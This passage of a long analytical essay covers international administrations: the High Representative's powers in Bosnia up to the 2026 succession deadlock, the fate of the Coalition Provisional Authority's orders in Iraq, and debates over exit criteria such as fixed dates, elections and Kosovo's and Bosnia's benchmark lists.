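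Perry (2003), in *Bosnia, an Intellectual Raj*, argued that the lack of protest suggested most Bosnians tacitly agreed with the impositions and dismissals. This is weak evidence, since Knaus and Martin report that hardly any judge dared to speak after the OHR suspended ten of them in a day. Polls are more useful. Szewczyk reports that in 2009, 60% of Bosniaks and 59% of Croats considered the office necessary, while 63% of Serbs did not. Szewczyk concluded that most uses of the powers were legitimate, but he could not justify the economic decrees, and he recommended a formal hearing before each decision.

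Rules imposed on how the three groups share power have lasted less well. Bosnia's Constitutional Court rejected election rules that Petritsch imposed in 2002 and others that Ashdown imposed on the divided city of Mostar in 2004. Almost everyone gains from a common currency, even those who wanted a different design, but an election rule that gives one group more seats takes them from another, and the losers have strong reason to keep fighting it after the High Representative has left.

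### The closure that did not happen

In June 2006 the Steering Board announced that it would close the OHR within a year. The EU would keep a representative in Sarajevo without the Bonn powers and rely on the prospect of EU membership to encourage reform. Christian Schwarz-Schilling, a former German minister who had replaced Ashdown, was to oversee the change and intervene less.

The political climate worsened almost at once. A package of constitutional reforms had narrowly failed in parliament that April. In the autumn election campaign, Milorad Dodik, then prime minister of Republika Srpska, talked of a referendum on independence, while the Bosniak politician Haris Silajdžić attacked the entity's right to exist. In February 2007 the Board postponed the closure to June 2008 and decided not to renew Schwarz-Schilling's mandate. According to ESI's *Legal Dynamite* (2007), influential members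 accused him of not using his powers aggressively enough, although he had taken over an office that was supposed to be closing.

In February 2008 the Board replaced the deadline with the "5+2" conditions. But foreign governments had already begun to withdraw people and money. The EU's military force shrank from 6,300 troops in December 2004 to 2,000 in September 2009. The OHR's staff fell from more than 700 in 1998 to 223 by 2009.

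### The quiet years

If dependency had been the main obstacle to agreement, Bosnian politicians should have compromised more once impositions became rare. There were only 12 in 2008. Valentin Inzko, an Austrian diplomat who held the post from 2009 to 2021, used its powers sparingly for most of his term.

Some compromises did follow. Bosnia's parliaments passed the laws on passports and border control that the EU required for visa-free travel, which Bosnians gained in December 2010. Voters wanted it badly, and the High Representative could not grant it by decree.

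Most disputes about the state itself were deadlocked. American and EU mediators failed to broker constitutional reform in October 2009. After the 2018 election, the Federation did not form a new government for the whole four-year term. Mostar went twelve years without a municipal election because its parties could not agree on replacements for Ashdown's rules. They reached agreement only in 2020, after a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights and with foreign mediators present.

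The original imposition, which Pepić blames for Mostar's paralysis, explains how the dispute began. But the parties still failed to agree for ten years after the Constitutional Court's ruling, when they had no imposed solution to rely on. The period is an imperfect test of the dependency argument, because the Bonn powers still existed and politicians could hope that someone would use them again. Even so, it suggests that leaders often refused to compromise because their voters would punish them for it, whatever the High Representative did.

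### Schmidt's impositions and Dodik's conviction

Inzko ended his restraint in July 2021, days before leaving office, by making genocide denial a crime. Serb politicians responded by boycotting the state's institutions. His successor was Christian Schmidt, a former German minister. Pepić notes that Schmidt was the only High Representative whom the Security Council never confirmed in any form. Russia and China proposed a resolution to close the office within a year, but no other member voted for it. Republika Srpska's leaders refused to recognise him.

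Schmidt changed the Federation's constitution just after the polls closed in the October 2022 election. In April 2023 he suspended part of it for a day so that a new coalition could take office without the approval of the Federation's Bosniak vice-president. This ended a deadlock that had lasted since 2018. Pepić objects that Schmidt had shaped a coalition to his own design, and that the intervention made Bosniak parties more likely to treat cooperation with Croats and Serbs as treason.

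In June 2023 Republika Srpska's assembly passed laws to stop publishing the High Representative's decisions and to disregard those of the Constitutional Court. Schmidt annulled both laws and amended the criminal code to make it an offence to disobey a High Representative. Dodik, by then president of Republika Srpska, signed the laws anyway.

On 26 February 2025 the state court sentenced Dodik to a year in prison and banned him from office for six years. The assembly retaliated by barring the state's police and courts from the entity, but the Constitutional Court blocked this. An appeals panel upheld the sentence on 1 August, and the election commission ended his presidency. The court let him pay a fine instead of going to prison. In October the assembly repealed several of the disputed laws and appointed an acting president, and the United States lifted its sanctions on Dodik. In November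 his ally Siniša Karan won the election to replace him.

Dodik had a public trial, defence lawyers and an appeal, none of which Ashdown had offered the politicians he dismissed. But Schmidt had written the offence to protect the authority of his office, and Petritsch had first created the court by decree. The procedure was unlikely to reassure Serb politicians who already considered Schmidt a usurper.

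### The vacancy of 2026

Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026. Tageblatt's *US-Diplomat soll in Bosnien Machtvakuum verhindern* (2026) reports that he did so under American pressure. The United States had been the office's strongest supporter for much of its history, but by late 2025 it was telling the Security Council that it was "no longer pursuing nation-building or heavy-handed international intervention".

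The United States and the main European governments then disagreed over his successor. The post customarily goes to a European. The United States had opposed at least three of the first seven holders, but the Europeans had appointed them anyway. This time the United States favoured a candidate whom France, Germany and Britain rejected. *Nachfolge von Christian Schmidt* (Rathfelder, 2026) reports that the Americans threatened consequences.

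The Board meant Schmidt's American deputy, Louis Crishock, to fill the gap only until 14 July (Mavrak, *Schmidt odlazi, Amerikanac od 1. srpnja privremeno na čelu OHR-a*, 2026). When its ambassadors still could not choose anyone that day, they agreed to keep him on (Federalna, *Ambasadori UO PIC-a*, 2026). Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, had been calling for a European candidate.

In October there was still no agreement on a successor. Šajinović (2026), in *OHR bez visokog predstavnika, nema dogovora o nasljedniku*, wrote that the office had no permanent head for the first time since the war. In December, Federalna reported that the members still had no candidate, and Crishock was still acting head.

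Crishock inherited the Bonn powers, but the Board said he would act under its political leadership. If anyone challenged earlier decisions, he would take all necessary measures with the Board's explicit authority and guidance, according to Federalna's *PIC imenovao Louisa J. Crishocka za vršioca dužnosti visokog predstavnika za BiH* (2026). The Board, which could not agree on a name, may also find it hard to agree on imposing a law.

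### If the office closed

Closing the High Representative's office would not automatically cancel the laws that High Representatives have imposed. The Constitutional Court has treated them as Bosnian laws since 2000, so they would stay in force until a parliament changed them or the court struck them down. When Schmidt left, Jerković (2026) wrote in Sarajevo, in *PIC traga za novim imenom, ko će u fotelju Christiana Schmidta?*, that Republika Srpska's leaders were celebrating in vain because earlier decisions were not at risk.

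Those leaders see the law differently. The entity's public broadcaster, RTRS, called Schmidt's term an illegitimate political episode. If he never lawfully held the post, his decisions were void from the start, including the one that created the criminal offence of which the court convicted Dodik. Closing the office would not settle that dispute, but it would remove the official who could annul a law based on the Serb view. The decision would then fall to the Constitutional Court, whose authority Republika Srpska also contests, partly because three of its nine judges are foreigners.

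Bosnian politicians disagree about what would happen if the High Representative could no longer overrule them. Republika Srpska's leaders say Bosnians would then have to negotiate with one another. Many Bosniak politicians fear that Republika Srpska would take over state property and powers and eventually try to secede. The EU's troops could stay, because they have a separate Security Council mandate, but they cannot annul laws.

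European governments have their own reason to want the office closed eventually, because a country under this kind of supervision cannot join the EU. In 2009 the EU members of the Steering Board said they would not consider an application while the OHR existed, but they have since softened that position. Bosnia applied in 2016 and became a candidate in 2022, while the office was still open.

Pepić offers three ways forward. The Security Council could formally authorise the Bonn powers and review them regularly. The OHR could move to Brussels and use the powers only to prevent the country's break-up. Or the OHR could close, with constitutional guarantees for minorities and a promise of severe international isolation for anyone who attempted secession or ethnic domination. Russia would probably veto formal authorisation. The promise of isolation would depend on Washington and the European capitals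 acting together, and in 2026 they could not agree on who should run the office.

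## Laws that outlast the lawmaker: the occupation authority in Iraq

The High Representative's office is still open, so nobody yet knows what Bosnians will do with its laws once it closes. Iraqis have had more than 22 years to change the laws of the CPA, which governed them for less than fourteen months. They have replaced many, but others remain, including rules on patents, banking and broadcasting.

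### What an occupier may change

The Fourth Geneva Convention adds specific limits to the Hague rule that an occupier must respect existing law. Stahn explains that Article 47 restricts changes to an occupied territory's institutions, while Article 64 requires the occupier to keep the existing criminal law. Article 64 also lets the occupier make rules essential for its security, for carrying out the Convention or for orderly government. A new chapter of patent law is harder to justify under those exceptions than a curfew.

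CPA lawyers relied on Resolution 1483 for wider powers. Brown (2008) wrote *The Fate of CPA Orders in Iraq after June 30* just before the handover. He accepts that the resolution's aim of letting Iraqis choose their own political future left some room for such powers, but he calls the CPA's reading expansive and sometimes "implausibly ambitious". In October 2003 the Security Council stressed in Resolution 1511 that the CPA's role was temporary, and it treated the Iraqi Governing Council as embodying the country's sovereignty.

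Resolution 1483 supports some of the CPA's laws much better than others. Creating an electoral commission served the resolution's purpose directly, because Iraqis could not elect a government without one, but opening the economy to foreign investors did not. Carsten Stahn makes a similar distinction in a later paper, *Accountability And Legitimacy In Practice*, where he advises outside administrators to build institutions and be restrained about rewriting laws.

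The CPA seems to have noticed that Regulation 1 was older than the resolution it relied on. When it printed the regulation in Iraq's Official Gazette that June, it changed the date to 23 May, the day after the Council's vote, according to *Status of Coalition Provisional Authority Regulations, Orders, Memoranda and Notices*, a guide by GJPI, an American legal project on Iraq.

### Sistani and the early handover

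Bremer had planned to stay past June 2004. In September 2003 he published a seven-step plan under which Iraqis would write a constitution, approve it in a referendum and elect a government before the CPA gave up power. The plan would probably have kept the CPA in Baghdad until 2005 or later.

Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the most senior cleric of Iraq's Shia majority, had already objected to the way the plan would begin. In June 2003 he ruled that the occupiers had no right to choose who would write the constitution, and that Iraqis had to elect the drafters. Bremer thought an election would take too long to organise because Iraq had no voter register or electoral law. But Shia members of the Governing Council would not defy Sistani, and the drafting never began.

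Attacks on American troops increased that autumn, and President Bush faced an election in November 2004. His government therefore decided to hand over power before Iraq had a new constitution. Under the November 2003 agreement with the Governing Council, caucuses of local notables in Iraq's eighteen provinces would pick an interim assembly, which would choose a government to take power in June 2004. An elected assembly would write the constitution afterwards.

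Sistani rejected the caucuses too, and in January 2004 about 100,000 people marched in Baghdad to demand elections. The UN sent Lakhdar Brahimi, who concluded that Iraq could not hold credible elections by June but might do so around the end of the year. Sistani accepted the delay. The Americans dropped the caucuses but kept their date for the handover, and Brahimi helped to choose an interim government. The CPA left on 28 June 2004, two days ahead of schedule, to avoid attacks timed for the official date. Iraqis voted on 30 January 2005.

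Sistani wanted elections but never asked for an early handover. His refusal made the long plan unworkable. American casualties and the coming presidential election probably explain why the new timetable was so short.

Brown reports that he also said the next government should not feel bound by decisions made under occupation. In June 2004 he warned the Security Council against endorsing the interim constitution that the CPA and the Governing Council had written. The Security Council left it out of Resolution 1546.

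### A hundred orders

The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) issued regulations to set up its own institutions and orders to bind Iraqis. Its *CPA Official Documents* lists twelve regulations, and orders numbered up to 100. There was no Order 85, and the CPA rescinded eleven of the others. Bremer therefore left behind fewer than ninety orders, though critics often say he left a hundred.

The early handover made the CPA hurry. It had issued 64 orders by mid-March 2004, when its general counsel, Castle, drafted a cable for Bremer to sign. *Pending Orders and Regulations* (Castle, 2004) listed 57 more orders and regulations to finish by 30 June. Castle rated 14 of them "mission critical", 15 "very important" and 28 "important". Orders that created commissions and offices had the highest priority, because new bodies needed time to hire staff and start work. He also expressed concern about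 whether the Governing Council could absorb so much legislation. The CPA issued about 35 more orders before it closed, including a traffic code that it hoped would give local officials fewer chances to take bribes.

Castle describes the CPA working closely with Iraqi ministers, and sometimes with academics and business leaders. Brown writes that the CPA drafted nearly all its orders in secret and issued most of them in English, with Arabic versions that reached Iraqis only after the orders had taken effect. Both accounts could be true, because ministers and members of the Governing Council saw many drafts that the public did not. But the CPA had chosen the Council's members.

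### How the orders stayed in force

The most important clause was Article 26 of the interim constitution of March 2004, which kept the CPA's laws in force until Iraqi legislation rescinded or amended them. On its last day, the CPA issued Order 100, which passed most of Bremer's powers under those laws to the Iraqi prime minister (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2004). One was the power to enforce a ban on inciting violence through the media. Bremer had used it that March to close a Shia newspaper, which helped to set off an uprising. Order 100 kept this power but gave media organisations a right of appeal to a court.

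The permanent constitution of 2005 annulled nearly all of the interim one, including Article 26. But Article 130 of the new constitution kept existing laws in force until they were annulled or amended, which covered the CPA's laws without mentioning them.

Each order therefore stayed in force unless a majority in parliament voted to repeal it, and a majority was hard to assemble. In the election of December 2005, the largest alliance won 128 of 275 seats, ten short of a majority. Until 2010 Iraq also had a three-member Presidency Council, in practice a Kurd, a Shia and a Sunni. Any of the three could veto a law unless three-fifths of parliament, or 165 members, voted to override the veto.

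The CPA also gave some officials terms that would outlast it. It appointed inspectors-general in the ministries for five years, and gave the same term to the head of its anti-corruption commission, the judge Radhi al-Radhi. Brown noted at the time that such people would be difficult to remove. In practice, a fixed term gave limited protection. Al-Radhi fled to the United States in 2007 after threats, and told Congress that 31 of his employees had been murdered.

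Some laws lasted because influential groups gained from them. Politicians could use de-Baathification to exclude their rivals. The central bank law, which restricted lending to the government, suited the foreign creditors who agreed in November 2004 to cancel 80% of what Iraq owed them. They tied part of that relief to a programme with the International Monetary Fund.

The CPA could have written its commercial orders to expire a year after an elected parliament first met. Letting everything expire would have been reckless, because the courts, the central bank and the electoral commission were already working under CPA rules. Brown points out that new Arab governments have nearly always kept the laws they found, and he expected Iraqis to replace the CPA's orders piece by piece. They have mostly done so:

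| Order | Subject | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (May 2003) | Removal of Baath party members | Slightly amended in June 2004; replaced by Law 10 of 2008, which Iraq still applies |
| 2 (May 2003) | Dissolution of the army | Amended in September 2003 and June 2004; no later government restored the old army |
| 39 (September 2003) | Foreign investment | Amended in December 2003; repealed by Law 13 of 2006, which parliament amended in 2010 and 2015 |
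| 65 (March 2004) | Media and telecoms regulator | Still the regulator's legal basis in the mid-2020s |
| 81 (April 2004) | Patents and plant varieties | Plant chapter cancelled in 2013; patent rules remain |
| 92 (May 2004) | Electoral commission | Replaced in 2007 and again in 2019 |
| 96 (June 2004) | Election rules | Replaced in 2005 and several times since |

An order could remain law and still have little effect. Ali Allawi, a former Iraqi minister quoted by GJPI, wrote that judges were reluctant to apply the more controversial orders and left some "to gather dust". Iraqi legal handbooks usually work amendments into the text of the law, but they print the CPA's amendments beside it. Officials and judges in the Kurdistan Region accept CPA laws only on matters reserved for the federal government. When GJPI wrote, nobody had asked Iraq's Federal Supreme Court to decide whether the CPA's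 laws were valid.

### The Baath party and the army

Bremer signed Order 1 four days after he reached Baghdad. It barred the top four ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public employment and dismissed every full party member from the top three levels of management in ministries, state companies, hospitals and universities. Many Iraqis had joined the party to get or keep a job. The order removed tens of thousands of people from their posts, including thousands of teachers, regardless of what each had done. In November 2003 Bremer let the Governing Council take over enforcement. The council's commission, led by Ahmed Chalabi, a formerly exiled politician, applied the order more harshly, and Bremer later called the transfer a mistake.

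A week after Order 1, Order 2 dissolved the army, the defence ministry and several security services, and officially put about 400,000 soldiers out of work. The CPA founded a new army that August but barred it from internal security work. By March 2004, Castle was listing a draft order that would let the new army fight insurgents.

Repealing Order 2 would not have brought the old army back, but de-Baathification could continue only if someone kept enforcing it, and Iraqi politicians chose to do so. The 2005 constitution preserved the de-Baathification commission, and in 2008 parliament replaced Order 1 with the Accountability and Justice Law. According to Shafaq News' *Iraq's Judiciary* (2025), the law bars former party members from senior public posts, with limited exceptions.

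In its best-known decision, the successor commission barred nine mainly Sunni parties and 458 individuals from the March 2010 election, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *De-Baathification As A Political Tool* (2010). Chalabi and the commission's executive director were standing for a rival alliance. The number of barred candidates later passed 500, and an appeals panel reinstated only 26, according to Carnegie's *De-Baathification Saga Verdict* (2010).

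The bans have continued. Parties put forward 7,926 candidates for the November 2025 election, according to Rudaw's *Over 780 disqualified from Iraq's November parliamentary vote over Ba'ath ties*. The electoral commission disqualified 796, including 370 with alleged links to the Baath party. By the time of a later Rudaw report, 74 of the 796 had won their appeals. Former prime minister Haider al-Abadi's coalition complained of "whimsical" exclusions and asked for a clearer law (Shafaq News' *Al-Nasr Coalition* (2025)). The de-Baathification body was still at work in July 2026, when the Iraqi agency Noon News reported that the body had begun helping victims of Saddam's government claim compensation.

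### Foreign investment

Before the invasion, Iraq let only its own citizens and some other Arabs invest in companies. Order 39 let foreigners own all of an Iraqi business and take their profits abroad. It barred them from owning land and excluded natural resources, so it did not let them buy Iraq's oil, though critics sometimes say it did.

Parliament repealed Order 39 and replaced it with an investment law that kept much of the same approach. The new law, published in the Official Gazette of Iraq (2007), still lets investors take their capital and profits out of the country and excludes oil and gas production. It adds tax exemptions, which now last ten years, and requires investors to give Iraqi workers priority. Projects approved under earlier laws kept their tax exemptions until these ran out, so existing investors lost little from the repeal.

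### Patents and seeds

Order 81 barred Iraqi farmers from saving seed only from new varieties that a breeder had registered. To qualify, a variety had to be new, distinct, uniform and stable, a test that farmers' traditional varieties could not meet. Even for registered varieties, the ban could not take effect until the agriculture minister issued rules. Many people believe the order banned all seed saving, a story that spread from *Iraq's new patent law* (2004), a report by the campaign groups Focus on the Global South and GRAIN. In February 2005 the groups added a clarification that farmers could still save traditional seed.

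The criticism is still serious after this correction. Iraq's 1970 patent law had not covered living things. *Saving Seed Under International Intellectual Property Treaties and Iraqi Patent Law* (Ali, 2018) describes how the CPA added 28 articles on plant varieties, some copied word for word from an international convention. Breeders got exclusive rights for 20 years, or 25 for trees and vines. The convention lets governments allow farmers to replant, on their own land, what they harvest from a protected variety, but the CPA left out that exception. The CPA also gave breeders from World Trade Organization members a right of priority when they applied for protection. Iraq was not a member, so its breeders could not expect the same right in return.

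The preamble to Order 81 (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2004) cites the Governing Council's desire for "significant change" in intellectual property. This is some evidence of Iraqi support, but it does not show that the plant chapter was essential to governing an occupied country. In 2013 parliament cancelled the chapter and passed its own law on plant varieties, according to UNEP's *Law No.15 of 2013 on Registration, Adoption and Protection of agricultural varieties*. The rest of the order has lasted longer, and *Patents in Iraq*, a guide by the intellectual property firm AGIP, lists the order as the country's patent law.

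### Elections and regulators

Order 96 made Iraq a single electoral district, so a party's seats depended on its share of the national vote. UN advisers favoured this because nobody had to draw boundaries or settle how many people lived in each province. But most Sunni Arabs boycotted the January 2005 election or were too frightened to vote. Turnout in Anbar, a mainly Sunni province, was about 2%. Sunni Arabs won roughly 17 of the 275 seats in the assembly that would write the constitution.

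With a fixed number of seats for each province, Anbar would have had its full share of members however few people voted. The assembly switched to provincial seats for the next election, that December. Parliaments have rewritten the rules several times since, and the 2025 election took place under an amended Iraqi law of 2018 (Shafaq News' *Disqualified candidates* (2025)).

The new regulators and watchdogs fared differently. Parliament gave the anti-corruption commission a new law in 2011 and abolished the inspectors-general in 2019, after critics complained that the inspectors had added another layer of corruption. The media regulator remained in place through several attempts to pass a new law for it.

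### How much of Iraq's later trouble came from the orders?

The economic orders did less than their supporters or critics expected. Violence kept most foreign investors away, and the CPA never carried out its early plans to privatise state companies. The election rules did more damage, because under them a Sunni boycott left Sunnis with almost no seats in the assembly that wrote the constitution. Negotiators added Sunni members to the drafting committee, but large majorities in two mainly Sunni provinces still voted against the constitution that October.

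Critics put most of the blame on Orders 1 and 2. In signing them, Bremer dismissed thousands of trained officers who knew where to find weapons, and the insurgency grew quickly in the months that followed. Some former officers later became commanders of Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of northern and western Iraq in 2014. The British public inquiry into the war concluded in 2016 that de-Baathification had done lasting harm, and that sparing the party's fourth rank could have made it far less damaging.

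Bremer replied that he had not broken up a working army. Most soldiers had already gone home, and looters had stripped their barracks. Recalling them would have meant putting Shia conscripts back under mainly Sunni officers, and Kurdish leaders might have refused to cooperate. This is a good answer to the claim that 400,000 men were waiting in barracks for orders, but it doesn't explain why the CPA took until late June 2003 to promise most of the soldiers regular pay, days after American soldiers had shot dead two former soldiers at a protest. The CPA could have registered and paid the men in May without recalling the old units.

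The two orders probably made the insurgency larger and better organised, but they did not start Iraq's collapse. Looters had emptied the ministries in April, before Bremer arrived, and the coalition had too few troops to stop them. The civil war that followed had other causes, including al-Qaeda's bombings of Shia civilians and killings by Shia militias.

Iraqi leaders became more responsible for the results over time. They wrote the 2008 law and decided whom to bar under it. The army that fled from Islamic State in Mosul in June 2014 was the new one, which the United States had spent years training. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki had chosen many of its commanders for their loyalty to him, and some had been collecting the pay of soldiers who did not exist.

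## Exit criteria: dates, standards and who judges them

The CPA left Iraq on a date the United States had chosen, whether or not Iraqi institutions were ready. Other administrators have waited for an event, usually an election, or for local institutions to meet a list of standards. All three kinds of exit criteria affect how administrators and local leaders behave long before anyone leaves.

### Leaving on a date

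A fixed date has an effect only if people believe it. When they do, administrators hurry, as the CPA's lawyers did in its last months. Local leaders know when they will become responsible, which gives them a reason to prepare, but armed groups also know how long they have to wait.

Exit dates can be unreliable, as they were for American troops in Bosnia. In November 1995 President Clinton said the troops would stay for about a year. He later extended their stay to June 1998, and in December 1997 he replaced the deadline with benchmarks.

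The Dayton agreement called for elections in Bosnia within nine months, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) had to certify that conditions were good enough. American officials pressed to meet that deadline. The OSCE's chairman, the Swiss foreign minister Flavio Cotti, certified the conditions in June 1996 but warned that the vote could make extreme nationalists look democratic. The three wartime nationalist parties won the elections in September.

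### Leaving after an election

An election gives outsiders a visible success and a local government to hand power to. It also favours whoever is best organised, which after a war is often an armed movement. In Liberia, the warlord Charles Taylor won the presidency in July 1997, UN observers left two months later, and civil war had returned by 1999. The outcome was better in Mozambique, where most fighters had left their armies before the election of October 1994. The peacekeepers went home within months, and the peace held for almost two decades.

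*Kosovo in Limbo* (Chesterman, 2001) reports that UN officials planning Kosovo's first general election mostly hoped campaigning would keep Albanian politicians peacefully occupied while independence was not up for discussion. They put this ahead of democratic legitimacy when explaining their plans. "Elections will buy us three years of stability," a senior OSCE official told Chesterman. Some officials admitted that they would have been less keen on the election if Thaçi's party had been ahead of Rugova's. The vote took place in November 2001, and the riots began 28 months later.

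### Institutions before elections

The political scientist Roland Paris made the best-known case against early elections in *At War's End* (2004). He studied fourteen peacebuilding missions of the late 1980s and 1990s and concluded that quick elections and free markets often revived the conflicts the missions were supposed to end. In Angola, for example, the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi lost the 1992 election and went back to war.

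Paris called his alternative "institutionalization before liberalization". Outsiders would first build courts, police and a working civil service. They would restrain hate speech, choose election rules that reward moderate candidates, and delay the vote until moderates had a chance of winning. He accepted that this meant longer missions with more outside control.

Later research partly supports him. In a 2013 study, Dawn Brancati and Jack Snyder compared elections held after civil wars and found that early ones raised the risk of renewed fighting. The risk was lower where one side had won outright, fighters had disarmed or peacekeepers were present.

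The main objection is that waiting to hold elections removes pressure on outsiders to leave. An elected government can claim to speak for the population when it tells them to go. Until there is one, the same foreigners decide how fast to build the institutions and whether those institutions are good enough.

East Timor partly supports both sides. UNTAET waited 22 months to hold a national election, which was peaceful, but the army it set up in the meantime still broke apart in 2006. Paris's argument is strongest for national elections between parties that still have armies. It is much weaker for village government, since the CNRT was already holding orderly local elections in 1999.

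### The UN's own answer

In November 2000 the Netherlands, then president of the Security Council, organised a debate on how the Council closes missions. The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, had written that some territories stayed unstable or fell back into violence after the Council ended or reduced a mission (United Nations, 2000).

Kofi Annan replied the following April in the United Nations' *No exit without strategy* (2001). He wrote that the purpose of a mission is a peace that lasts after it leaves. In a country recovering from civil war, this means people can settle their conflicts through the state instead of by fighting. He said such a peace requires security, working political institutions and economic recovery. He also wanted the Council to plan for the end of a mission before approving it, and an annex gave members questions to ask at each stage.

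Annan's questions were sensible, but they left open how much security or recovery was enough. Chesterman thought the larger problem was that the Council's leading members too often reversed the slogan to "no strategy without an exit", wanting to know when they could leave before they decided what to do.

In September 2001, the Council's members recorded their "agreement and commitment" in the UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2001). The Council was still discussing the subject in 2019, when Peru organised a briefing on mission transitions, and in 2020, when Tunisia convened another meeting, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023).

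### Caplan on exit and on measuring peace

In *Exit Strategies and State Building* (2012), the Oxford political scientist Richard Caplan brought together studies of how colonial governments, peace operations, international administrations and military occupations ended. He treats exit as a process that can take years, and favours smaller follow-on missions that protect what an administration has achieved. The head of the UN's office in Sierra Leone similarly called a civilian mission of this kind "less risky and less abrupt", according to UN News' *Successful UN peace operations must consider their exit at the outset*.

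Caplan's *Measuring Peace* (2019) is about how outsiders could know that a peace is strong enough for them to leave. He found that their organisations are much better at tracking their own work, such as the number of police they have trained, than at judging whether peace will last. More direct measures can also mislead. For example, attacks on a minority may fall because its members are safer, or because they have stopped leaving their villages. Caplan therefore wants people who know the place well to interpret the numbers, which makes the judgement better informed but also easier to dispute.

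### Kosovo: standards before status

Michael Steiner announced the policy of "standards before status" in April 2002, with a first set of benchmarks. His successor, Harri Holkeri, published the full standards in December 2003. They covered eight areas:

| Area | What Kosovo had to show |
|---|---|
| Democratic institutions | Fair elections, and a government and civil service open to every community |
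| Rule of law | Police and courts that treat everyone equally and act against organised crime |
| Freedom of movement | Safe travel without escorts, and free use of minority languages |
| Returns and community rights | Displaced people able to go home and take part in public life |
| Economy | Laws and budgets suitable for a market economy |
| Property rights | Courts that return homes and land to their owners |
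| Dialogue | Regular talks with Belgrade on practical matters |
| Kosovo Protection Corps | An emergency service, made up mainly of former Albanian guerrillas, that obeys the law and recruits minorities |

UNMIK and Kosovo's ministries divided the eight areas into about a hundred goals and listed actions, deadlines and responsible offices for each. The head of UNMIK regularly sent a technical assessment of progress to the Secretary-General, who attached it to his reports to the Security Council. The assessments gave no overall score, and there was no set pass mark for meeting the standards. The United States and five other governments, including Russia's, had promised a review in mid-2005, with talks on Kosovo's status to follow if there had been enough progress.

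Several of the standards concerned powers that UNMIK had reserved for itself, such as those over the police and courts. UNMIK was therefore partly assessing its own work, and if it found that the courts performed badly, Kosovars had to wait longer.

Opponents of independence could also stop Kosovo from meeting the standards. To meet them, Kosovo needed Serbs to return and join its institutions, and it needed Belgrade to talk. Belgrade urged Serbs to boycott the October 2004 election, and almost all of them did.

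Kai Eide already considered the policy unworkable in his first review, in 2004, and advised UNMIK to concentrate on the standards that mattered most to minorities. In his second review, in October 2005, he found that Kosovo had built new institutions quickly but that politicians often filled posts with party or clan allies. He described the justice system as the weakest institution. Returns had almost stopped, people were still illegally occupying large amounts of farmland and commercial property, and the economy was bleak.

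Eide nevertheless recommended status talks. "There will not be any good moment for addressing Kosovo's future status," he wrote. He thought Kosovo's institutions had developed about as far as they could while nobody knew what state they belonged to. The Council agreed to the talks the same month.

Kosovo therefore entered the status talks without having met the standards. The standards still had some value, since they gave ministries a programme of work, and Ahtisaari later turned some of the same demands into obligations under supervised independence. But they were based on the assumption that better institutions would make Kosovo's status easier to settle, and by 2005 the unsettled status was holding back the institutions.

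### Bosnia: the 5+2 conditions

In February 2008, the Steering Board adopted its own list of requirements for closing the Office of the High Representative (OHR). The five objectives and two conditions below come from the list OHR published. Most of the information on their status comes from OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), which covers the six months to mid-April 2026.

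| Requirement | Test set in 2008 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State property | A lasting division between the state and lower levels of government | Unmet; no law |
| Defence property | A lasting settlement of ownership | Unmet; part of the same dispute |
| Brčko | Completion of the arbitration award that made this northern district self-governing | Mostly good progress, with a new dispute over a Republika Srpska government office |
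| Fiscal sustainability | A permanent formula for sharing indirect taxes, and a national fiscal council | Fragile; the council exists but could not meet |
| Rule of law | A war crimes strategy, a law on aliens and asylum, and a justice reform strategy | All three adopted by the end of 2008, but the OHR still reports serious problems |
| First condition | Signing of a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the EU | Met in June 2008 |
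| Second condition | A positive assessment by the Steering Board, based on full compliance with the Dayton agreement | Not given |

The EU agreement has been in force since 2015. Its parliamentary committee met in September 2025 and March 2026 (European Parliament, 2026).

State property is the hardest objective. The Constitutional Court has ruled that only a law passed by the state parliament can divide it, and Republika Srpska rejects the ruling. In November 2025 members of parliament proposed a law under which the state would own the property and other authorities could use or own what they needed for their work. The main Croat party and parties from Republika Srpska rejected it. On 2 December 2026 Crishock still called the law an urgent obligation, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Crishock* (2026).

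Meanwhile, a temporary ban on disposing of state property blocks roads, mines and power projects. The Federation tries to obey the ban and loses investment. Republika Srpska, the side most opposed to a settlement, openly ignores it and so suffers least from the delay.

### What goes wrong with standards

International administrations sometimes hold territories to standards that established states don't meet. Bosnia has adopted its state budget on time only five times in 25 years, which the OHR treats as evidence of fragility. The US Congress has a worse record, having passed all its regular spending bills on time in only four years since the mid-1970s. UNMIK's rules for Kosovo included a European convention on national minorities that France has never signed. A late budget is an embarrassment in Washington, but Bosnian parties use one to deny money to institutions they want to abolish. A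 fragile state may therefore need a higher standard than a secure one, but outsiders who demand it should expect to stay a long time.

The Steering Board chose three documents as proof that Bosnia had established the rule of law, and Bosnia's authorities adopted all three within a year. In 2026 the Office of the High Representative was reporting under the same heading on corruption, court judgments that had been ignored, and two further laws on courts and judicial appointments. Adopting documents was too easy a test to show anything about how courts behave. But when an assessor adds demands after the first ones have been met, local leaders have less reason to believe that meeting the next ones will end the supervision.

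A fixed list can also leave out improvements. In October 2026 Bosnia used biometric voter identification and ballot scanners nationwide for the first time. Identification succeeded in more than 97% of cases and results came out faster, according to the High Representative's report in Slobodna Bosna's *OGLASIO SE OHR* (2026). The five objectives do not include cleaner elections, although these matter more to self-government than ownership of old barracks.

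UNMIK assessed Kosovo and the OHR reports on Bosnia, although a good enough report would eventually put their own staff out of work. It is hard to show that this conflict of interest has changed a finding, and there are also opposite incentives. By 2005 UNMIK's leaders wanted status talks to begin, so they had a reason to report progress.

The Steering Board makes the final decision on closing the Office of the High Representative in Bosnia, and its members pay for the office. In July 2026 Kaja Kallas confirmed that the EU wants it closed, as the United States does, according to Dnevnik.ba's *Europa i Amerika žele zatvaranje OHR-a* (2026). But Western governments have traditionally opposed any timetable that leaves out the 5+2 conditions, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Russia and China want closure without them. The second condition gives the Board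 almost complete discretion, because nobody has defined full compliance. Full compliance would be difficult to announce now, since Crishock warned in the latest report that Republika Srpska was moving towards de facto separation, according to Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Izvještaj Ureda visokog predstavnika u BiH*.

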